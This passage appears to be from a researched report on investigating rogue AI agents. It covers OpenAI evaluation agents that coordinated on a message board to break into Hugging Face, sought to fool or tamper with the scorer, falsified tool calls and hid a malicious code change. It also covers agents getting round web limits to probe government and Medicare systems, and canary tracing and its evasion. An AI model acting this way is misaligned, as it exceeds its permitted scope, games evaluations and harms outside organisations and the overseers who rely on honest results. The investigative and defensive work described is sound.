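On the evening of 8 July, one such agent posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

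The attack grew quickly because agents shared what they found. On 10 July, one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent posted a version that others could copy. Hundreds of agents then stopped other work to take part, some assigning jobs and others carrying them out. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined.

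This makes individual transcripts hard to interpret. Gruber and Hilgert's classes separate what a user asked for from what an agent started by itself, but many of these agents were doing jobs assigned by other agents. An examiner with only one transcript might find an order to attack Hugging Face and look for the person who gave it, even if it came from another agent. Wijk and colleagues could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them.

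In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. In a few cases an agent held back, but none tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

In its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In the passage of its timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reached the same view, though only "as far as we were able to infer".

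Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, worked. The best evidence for this is that the agents could already calculate the answers, called flags, and so had little reason to steal them. Within hours of setting up the message board, and two days before they got into Hugging Face, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags.

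But the agents did not submit the flags they had calculated. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They therefore looked for a way to make a false solution look genuine. The messages support this, since most of those sent between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack were about ways to fool or tamper with the scoring. The agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer judged them.

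OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they attacked another company to learn about the check.

The investigators also had an AI tool label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
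| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A job assigned by another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the tool had to assign each agent one main reason, it labeled about 60 with the scorer and about 30 with solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If 15 agents in the first group belonged in the second, the groups would be about equal. An error of that size is quite possible, because an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt either to copy the solution or to see how the scorer treated it.

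So the labels alone are weak support for METR's account. The flags and messages are much stronger evidence because they show what the agents already had and what they spent their time on, regardless of what their reasoning left out.

The first account seemed right because the agents downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark, including one of 731 megabytes. A victim who sees someone take test files will reasonably suspect that they want the answers, but the download would look the same if they wanted to study the scoring. OpenAI had the transcripts, but it published its first account just one day after learning that its agents were involved.

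The technical report that OpenAI published five weeks later still describes agents looking for solutions and does not make METR's distinction. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before it came out. On either account the agents were trying to get a passing score, but which account is right affects what would prevent another attack. A company that thought its agents were stealing answers might keep the answers off public platforms, which would do little to stop agents that had already calculated theirs.

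### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI agreed on the investigation's seven questions with Wijk and colleagues and chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

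They could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They therefore could not repeat the test with different instructions, for instance to see whether agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if told that nobody would read their transcripts.

The investigators got better data with each visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection would make almost any group of agents look intent on attacking. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen only because the agent had used the message board. To test how complete this set was, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimate that the set includes the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. But many transcripts had gaps, and agents also communicated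 in places that the investigators' copy of the board did not cover.

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small and obvious tests.

The biggest weakness is probably that people read very little of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

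The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

That bias matters most in judging whether the agents concealed their actions. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often tried to get past automated checks but rarely showed any sign of hiding from people, and an overly charitable reader would produce the same result. The investigators acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol could even have lied to them, although they noticed no case of it.

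The main numbers are more reliable than the judgements about why agents acted or whom they were trying to deceive. The investigators could count messages and match them to transcripts, but the judgements depend much more on the tool used to read the agents' reasoning.

### Other agents, investigated from outside

Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues at the forensics company Asymmetric Security had no access to OpenAI's records. For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), they spent 48 hours using only public data to study what other OpenAI agents had done between March and September.

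OpenAI limited the agents' access to the web, but they got round the limits by having other websites open pages for them, which left public traces. One of these sites, urlquery, checks links for malicious content and publishes a report on each, so anyone could see which pages an agent had requested. Web archives held records of other requests, and some agents had written to each other on a public wiki.

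The link to OpenAI was at first based on what the agents called themselves. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made 18,000 posts on the wiki under 3,700 different names. This is weak evidence because anyone can post under such a name. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* adds that OpenAI later confirmed that one group of agents had come from its systems. Transluce, a research lab that had studied many of the same traces, thought this group might be behind two of the incidents it found. OpenAI's confirmation is much better evidence of origin, but it does not show that every similar request came from OpenAI.

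Majid and colleagues inferred the agents' tasks from their searches. The agents looked for prescription figures from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, trade figures from a United Nations body, and statistics on American universities. The team wrote that this "suggests" research tasks on public health and other data, "possibly as part of an evaluation".

The cautious wording seems right, because the repeated searches are good evidence of the subject of the tasks but much weaker evidence of who set them or why. One small clue is a wiki post from June in which an agent sought exact prescription figures for areas of the state of Victoria. It asked for other agents' answers as well as ways to get the data, which would make sense if several agents had the same question, as they would in a test or in training.

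The researchers cited by Ars Technica thought the agents on the wiki were probably taking a test of their hacking skills, based on posts about escaping a sandbox and attacking the wiki. But in the traces that Majid and colleagues studied, agents began with ordinary research and turned to such methods when they could not get the data. An agent's behavior when it is stuck can therefore be a poor guide to its instructions.

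OpenAI's account mostly agrees with Asymmetric's. A spokesperson told AFP that most of the activity reviewed so far involved "routine research tasks", and that its models often treat government websites as authoritative (The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*). This supports the inference about the kind of task, but it does not confirm any particular task or show whether it was part of an evaluation. It also describes only what the agents were assigned to do, and they went on to look for exposed configuration files and to try to make a US Department of Education database return extra records. Majid and colleagues found no proof that either attempt worked.

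They could not determine whether the agents meant to hide. Some had opened private accounts on urlquery, which kept their searches out of public view, and one had used a mailbox that deleted itself after 48 hours. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, citing the Financial Times, reports that restrictions on the agents might instead explain this behavior. An agent could have opened an account to get more use out of the service, and the mailbox may delete itself regardless of what its user wants. The headlines about agents covering their tracks overstate this evidence. The agents' written reasoning might help settle the question, but only OpenAI would have it.

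### The Medicare portal

Smalley (2026) notes in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that most of the data Asymmetric traced was public. But Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data, because some records were missing or private.

In one Australian case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Mint, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Officials said that the portal contains no individual medical records and that the systems behind Medicare were unaffected. The government said OpenAI had been training the model to do medical research online. If so, Asymmetric's guess that the agents were being evaluated was close but not quite right, at least for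 this one.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, about the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It had told Hugging Face within a day of finding the first sign of a link. This may be partly because Hugging Face had noticed and announced the attack itself, which gave OpenAI something to compare its records with.

It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the Medicare access, so the 84 days do not show how long it waited before telling anyone. According to a slide Arent saw at OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, the company's investigation covered more than 7 billion agent runs. Searching that many runs could explain slow detection, but it wouldn't justify a delay after someone had found the access. In either case, the agency could not check its systems or warn anyone during the 84 days unless it noticed the intrusion on its own.

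### Responsibility when nobody wanted the harm

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it assigned each agent to break into one program through one specified flaw. The agents pursued a passing score, and many also worked to help other agents get one. Breaking into Hugging Face served that goal but was not part of the assigned task. It also did not serve OpenAI's purpose, because a faked pass would have made the measurement worthless.

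According to AFP, no US federal law specifically governs models like these, so a claim over the attack would depend on older, more general laws. Those laws can support opposite conclusions.

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, which is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI intended this. Davis Lu, by contrast, had written the lockout code himself. Knowingly running agents that had broken out before, as a prosecutor could argue OpenAI did, is at most recklessness, which is different from intending to enter Hugging Face's servers.

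A civil negligence claim does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonably careful company would have prevented the attack, and OpenAI's technical report contains much of the evidence it would need. On or around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after another alert, staff linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within the week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

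OpenAI could answer that, before restarting, it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about. The agents then got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They also relied on passwords that Hugging Face's users had left exposed and flaws in Hugging Face's own servers, which could reduce any compensation. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial.

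OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the message board's significance in early July. That may be true, but it is a weak defence for the company as a whole, because other staff had twice seen agents use such a board. As at Volkswagen, what the company knew depends partly on which employees' knowledge is attributed to it.

Another approach would treat the agents like employees. An employer often has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. Under this rule, Hugging Face would not have to prove negligence, and developers would have a strong reason to contain their agents. However, courts developed the rule for people. Its supporters would also have to explain why an attack on an outside company counts as part of a task limited to one program.

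All these arguments depend on evidence that the developer holds. Wijk and colleagues want companies to bring in independent researchers early, as OpenAI did, and METR had already described in July what such an investigation could cover. The scope of the OpenAI investigation excluded some of METR's questions, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Discoveries in September suggest that it was. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Transluce's finding that agents on routine tasks had probed other data providers for flaws. Those agents were not taking a hacking test, so the fact that ExploitGym is one cannot fully explain the behaviour.

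Investigators who work by invitation also face pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they worried about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The Australian government has opened its own investigation into the Medicare case. It does not need to stay on good terms with OpenAI in the same way, but it will still need the company's transcripts to find out what the agent's instructions were.

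## Tracing an agent to the account that runs it

In July 2026, Hugging Face had the traces of an attack and OpenAI had the accounts behind it, but it took them days to connect the two. Like Hugging Face, most victims of an agent can at first see its messages or network traffic, but not who runs it. If the agent uses a hosted model, the vendor logs the time and customer account for every call to that model. But the vendor can't see what the agent does with the model's answers, and a victim's complaint doesn't let it quickly pick out one session among the thousands running at the time.

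Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an agent to its account by planting distinctive content, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent has to send what it reads to the model, so the canary ends up in the vendor's log, where the vendor can search for it. Model fingerprints identify a model from its outputs, but can't distinguish one customer of that model from another.

### The four steps

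The protocol needs an authority that vendors recognise, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. Suppose an agent runs a refund scam by text message, and a target reports it.

1. The authority takes over the target's side of the conversation and places canaries in its replies.
2. It notes when the agent read them, and sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each vendor that takes part.
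3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that match. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or pass the candidates to the authority for investigation.

The authority doesn't need to know which vendor the agent uses, and it doesn't see other customers' sessions, because the search takes place inside the vendor's own systems. The time window keeps the search small.

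Some agents don't accept messages, so the authority has to guess where they will go next. If an agent is working through a company's computers in order, the defenders can plant a canary file on the next one and set an alert for when something opens it. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search fails. A canary in a public place may also identify the account of an unrelated agent that happened to read it, so the authority needs a separate reason to think the reader was the culprit.

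### Exact text and meaning

The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, such as the return number RMA-7T4Q19. Six random letters and digits have about 2.2 billion combinations, so another session is very unlikely to contain the same number by chance. In the tests by Chocron and colleagues, a text search found every code that had reached the model.

Not every code reaches the model. Many web agents strip or summarise a page before passing it on, and codes in file names and visible text survived this better than codes in hidden parts of the page. A voice agent may mishear a code, and an agent in a long conversation may lose one by replacing early messages with a summary. An operator who wants to avoid tracing can also have another program reword everything before it reaches the model.

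Chocron and colleagues therefore also use meaning or style as canaries, such as the caller's anger, a topic or a habit of speech in a phone call. An angry message is usually still angry after someone rewords it. The vendor can't search for anger as text, so it trains a classifier to estimate, from the session's text or the model's internal activity, which properties are present.

Many callers are angry, so a single property such as anger is not enough to identify one. The authority therefore draws *k* properties at random from a list and keeps the draw secret from the operator. The vendor then looks for sessions that contain at least *m* of them. In the conversation tests, the list has 30 properties, so there are 142,506 possible draws when *k* = 5.

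Suppose each property appears in a tenth of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. A search for one property would flag 10% of them, and a search for at least three out of five would flag about 0.9%. Requiring all five would flag only one in 100,000, but the vendor would miss the agent if any property was lost in transmission.

The operator may know the whole list, but not which properties will be drawn from it. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, the operator escapes by removing at least three of the five drawn. An operator who always removes the same 15 of the 30 listed properties would escape half the time, and would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that carry information the agent needs, so that removing them should also make the agent worse at its job.

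### Results in three settings

For the conversation tests, a small language model wrote about 200,000 twelve-message exchanges. It planted a property by rewriting one of the user's messages. The web tests used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. In the cyber tests, an agent tried to solve 15 practice hacking challenges while reading web pages that contained the canaries.

These are the results with five properties planted:

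| Setting | Matches required | Found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In general rephrasing, the operator's software rewords everything without a list of properties to look for. In targeted rewriting, it has the list and changes any property it finds. Targeted rewriting works much better on conversations than on web pages because each property was planted in a single message, whereas a web page repeats its subject in its headings, menus and text. The false-positive rate for web pages is high. Requiring all five properties lowers it to 2.0%, but the vendor then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages.

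An operator who knows the list can usually escape in a short conversation, at least at this setting. Chocron and colleagues argue that escaping makes the agent less effective. In conversations with nine planted properties, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scammer whose agent loses a quarter of the figures in a conversation will probably make mistakes that the target notices. In the hacking tests, targeted rewriting cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six properties planted, and from 31% to 9% with seven.

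These drops in solve rate come from tests with more properties than those in the table, so they don't show how much the escapes in the table lowered the solve rate. The solve rates are also noisy. With five properties, the agent did slightly better with targeted rewriting (25%) than without it (21%), but each run had only about 28 sessions. Small models did the rewriting, and a stronger one might lower the solve rate less.

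Planting more properties helps the vendor somewhat. With nine, the vendor still found 84.7% of the conversations after targeted rewriting. But that result must come from a lenient threshold, because requiring four of the nine lowered the figure to 47%.

An operator could instead discard any input that contains too many properties from the list. Because the operator doesn't know which properties were drawn, it would also have to discard a lot of innocent material. At thresholds that kept the vendor's false positives below 1%, this rule discarded 84% of ordinary conversations and 46% of ordinary web pages. Losing that many conversations would ruin a customer-service agent, but it might not stop a scammer with a long list of telephone numbers, who can easily start another conversation.

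All these figures come from the researchers' own data, not from a vendor's live logs. The conversations were about everyday assistance, and none was a scam. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues did not test unmarked ones of the same length, so the classifier may have scored higher partly because the marked ones contained more text. The false-positive rate for hacking was measured on 150 sessions, so a single false match changes it by 0.7 percentage points.

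### One right candidate among 150 wrong ones

For a vendor with many conversations, even a 1.5% false-positive rate produces many wrong matches. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from Chocron and colleagues, that 10,000 conversations are active in the time window and one of them is the scammer's. The search would return about 150 wrong conversations and would include the right one 96.4% of the time. A conversation picked at random from the results would have less than a 1% chance of being the scammer's.

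The authority can repeat the exercise with fresh canaries. If the vendor keeps only the candidates that match in all three of three rounds, about 0.03 wrong candidates remain on average (10,000 × 0.015³), assuming false matches are independent. The right one stays on the list about 90% of the time, or 57% if the operator rephrases everything. If the vendor requires only two matches out of three, about seven wrong candidates remain on average, but the right one stays on the list more than 99% of the time, or 92% after rephrasing.

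But false matches are probably not independent. For example, a company that runs a complaints line has angry customers in every round. Drawing new properties each time helps less if some sessions set off many of the classifier's detectors at once, and the hacking tests suggest that some do. In those tests, an ordinary session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or 22.5%. If the detectors fired independently at that rate, at least four out of a set of five would fire in about 1% of sessions. The measured rate was 3.6%, although with 150 sessions part of the difference could be due to chance.

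Another problem is that large customers are more likely to be matched by mistake. The agent may have started a new session between rounds, so the vendor has to compare accounts rather than sessions. A company with 100 sessions running at once has a 78% chance of at least one false match in any given round, and a 47% chance of false matches in all three. The vendor would have to adjust for the size of each account, or its biggest customers would keep appearing as suspects.

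A vendor could also settle many cases by comparing the candidates' sessions with the authority's copy of the conversation, but someone would then have to read the sessions of about 150 customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Where the trail stops

The protocol finds nothing if the operator runs the model on their own machines, because then no vendor has a log. It also depends on the vendor being honest and cooperative. A vendor in another country may ignore the request, and some vendors agree not to store their business customers' prompts.

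Tracing an agent to the correct account can still identify the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a trade in stolen API keys. Anyone who uses a stolen key gets computing power at the owner's expense, and the vendor's log records the activity under the owner's account. One political hacker in Europe ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, using a tool that mixed the attack traffic with the owners' own. A canary search would have led to the accounts of the keys' owners, who were also victims. The vendor could then have cancelled the keys, but an authority that treated the account holders as suspects would have accused people whose keys had been stolen.

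A vendor can sometimes identify the person behind an account by reading what they typed. In the same report, Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably living in Changsha, and identifies two of them as undergraduates. One was being interviewed for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group scanned foreign governments' networks and collected military documents, and Anthropic calls the operation espionage. But it also reports that the group's hands-on break-ins all targeted victims inside China. Knowing where the students studied doesn't show whether they were working for a state agency, hoping to impress an employer or practising.

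### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a vendor identifying who was behind an agent. It reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them. It concluded with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

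Anthropic's full report of November 2025 describes the attack phase by phase but doesn't explain why the company blames China. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's article *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The attackers also mostly worked from 9 to 6, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He added that he could not disclose all the evidence.

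The working hours are weak evidence, because they also fit a normal working day in Singapore, Taiwan or Western Australia. The holiday narrows the location a little more, though anyone who wanted to look Chinese could stop work that day. The overlap in infrastructure is potentially much stronger evidence, because an impostor can't easily attack from another group's servers. But outsiders can't check this overlap without the network addresses, which Anthropic did not publish.

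Most of the criticism was about the evidence missing from Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise, meaning the addresses, files and other traces that defenders use to recognise an attacker. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who objected that it lacked both indicators and any "attribution hint". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that, without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. That helps those organisations defend themselves but doesn't let the public judge the claim about China.

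The academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mainly doubted Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, but Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, questioned whether the operation looked like Chinese espionage. She found it odd that a state group with access to private models would use an American one whose maker was likely to notice, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. This is possible but very hard to test, because getting caught would then count as success. The group may simply have preferred Claude and expected to go unnoticed.

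In its September 2026 report, Anthropic calls a campaign it documented in November 2025, evidently this one, "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than the earlier "high confidence". It doesn't explain the change, and the new wording may just be a standard phrase. Anthropic also warns in the report that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what used to take a skilled team. The scale of the 2025 attack is therefore not much evidence of state involvement either.

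Anthropic's attribution may well be right. The company had the attackers' prompts, which few investigators get, and it could ban the accounts without knowing who they belonged to. But most of Klein's reasons for the attribution came from comparing the accounts with outside evidence, such as earlier groups' servers and a ministry's interests. Even after a perfect canary search, an investigator would still have had to make those comparisons.

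### Identifying agents in advance

A canary search begins after someone has noticed the harm. Some researchers would rather have agents identify themselves from the start. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of a system an identifier, to which others could attach information about it. A website operator who had trouble with an agent could then give the identifier to its issuer and ask for help.

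Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, note that no identity standard in production traces an agent's authority back to a human. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, has no built-in auditing, and A2A, a protocol for agents to talk to each other, has only an identifier for matching related messages.

An identifier that anyone can copy is weak evidence of who runs an agent, so it needs a signature. The agent's software signs each web request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature. An internet standard for this, HTTP Message Signatures, has existed since 2024. When agents on a public wiki called themselves OpenAI's, signatures would have let readers check the claim.

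A valid signature shows who holds the key, which is often the company that runs the agent service, not the customer who gave the order. A thief can use a stolen signing key just as well as a stolen API key. A dishonest operator can also leave the signature off without attracting attention, as long as most traffic is unsigned. So signatures mainly help honest operators prove that an agent is theirs. If the operator is honest but careless, that is enough for the victim to know at once whom to call. Canaries are still necessary for agents whose operators don't want to be found.

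### Records that the agents cannot rewrite

Tracing an agent to an account also depends on complete records, which the agents or their operators may control. Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD to record what groups of agents do, on the assumption that the suspects themselves write the log. Nobody has built or tested the design yet.

HANSARD places recorders at five points an agent must pass through to do anything: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages to other agents, writing to memory and handing over a task. The recorders are separate from the agents and take no instructions from them. They number the entries, so an examiner can see if someone removed one. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without changing all the later ones. The recorders also keep publishing a short summary hash, so the owner can't replace the whole log unnoticed.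 The log misses actions that bypass the recorders, such as hidden signals between agents.

Even a complete record can leave it unclear which agent caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a given agent. Suppose a fraudulent payment needs one approval and any of three agents would give it. If one agent were removed, another would approve the payment, so none of the three is necessary. Sardianos and colleagues call spreading harm over agents in this way "attribution laundering".

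Their remedy is to replay the events many times, leaving out one agent at a time and then all of them. Let V be the fall in the probability of harm when all the agents are left out, and v₁, v₂ and so on the fall when only the first or the second is. They then calculate:

ρ = (V − (v₁ + v₂ + …)) / V

In the payment example, leaving out all three agents prevents the harm, so V is 1. Leaving out any single agent changes nothing, so each v is 0 and ρ = 1, its highest value, which means that the harm came from the combination. If instead one agent finds the account, another writes the payment order and a third sends it, leaving out any of them prevents the harm, so each v is 1 and ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2.

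A high value doesn't prove that anyone spread the harm on purpose, because companies run spare agents for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a service going when one fails. To identify who was responsible, an investigator has to follow the record of who delegated what to whom back to a person or company. Exact replays are also impossible if the agents used a vendor's model that the vendor has since changed. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues would withhold any claim about cause.

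They also set out how much evidence each kind of claim needs. An ordinary log supports only hypotheses. A sealed, complete record supports a description of what happened. A claim about cause needs replays as well, and naming a person or organisation needs all of this plus independent records from separate organisations. The published case against GTG-1002 falls far short of that standard, since the public has only one company's account. The standard is probably too strict for deciding whether to ban an account, where a mistake is easy to correct, but it seems about right for accusing a government.

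### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains logging duties, but they don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 26(6) requires organisations using these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk duties. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

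These rules will help someone wrongly refused a loan more than someone harassed by an anonymous agent. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which wrote code and blog posts, is probably not high-risk under the Act. A scam operation would ignore a duty to keep logs that incriminate it. The duties also apply to those who build or use high-risk systems, not to every company that hosts a language model, so they don't guarantee that vendors will keep the logs a canary search depends on.

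Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intruders can go unnoticed and how long lawsuits take. They suggest keeping hashes of the text for years and the text itself for a shorter time. Keeping the hashes takes little storage and exposes little, but a hash can only confirm that a surviving copy is genuine and can't recover text that everyone has deleted.

### The privacy objection

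Longer logs and permanent identifiers create records about people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent shows the same identifier on every website, the sites can combine their records and learn what its owner reads, buys and asks about. The owner might be someone looking up an illness, or a journalist collecting documents from a government that wants to identify who is interested in them.

An agent's identifier can work like a car's number plate, which means nothing to passers-by and leads to a name only when someone with legal authority asks the registry. But websites could still recognise an agent that used the same identifier each time. To avoid this, an agent could use a different identifier on each site, with only the issuer able to connect them, or use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is registered without revealing which registered agent it is. The scheme can trace an agent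 that does harm only if somebody can undo that anonymity, and everyone then has to trust them not to misuse that power.

Chocron and colleagues propose using canaries to trace agents without "continuous identity exposure". Ordinary operators don't register or reveal anything, and the vendor searches only after an incident. This is an advantage over permanent identifiers. But the protocol requires vendors to keep everyone's conversations linked to their accounts, at least for a while, and each search covers every customer who was active at the time.

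A vendor can find a scammer's agent by searching a ten-minute window for sessions with a certain topic, mood and style, but a government could use the same request to look for critics. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate basis, and to limit and record those requests. They also want vendors to keep each request secret from the operator. This makes sense when the operator is a criminal, but the owner of a wrongly flagged account may never learn of the search and so can't object.
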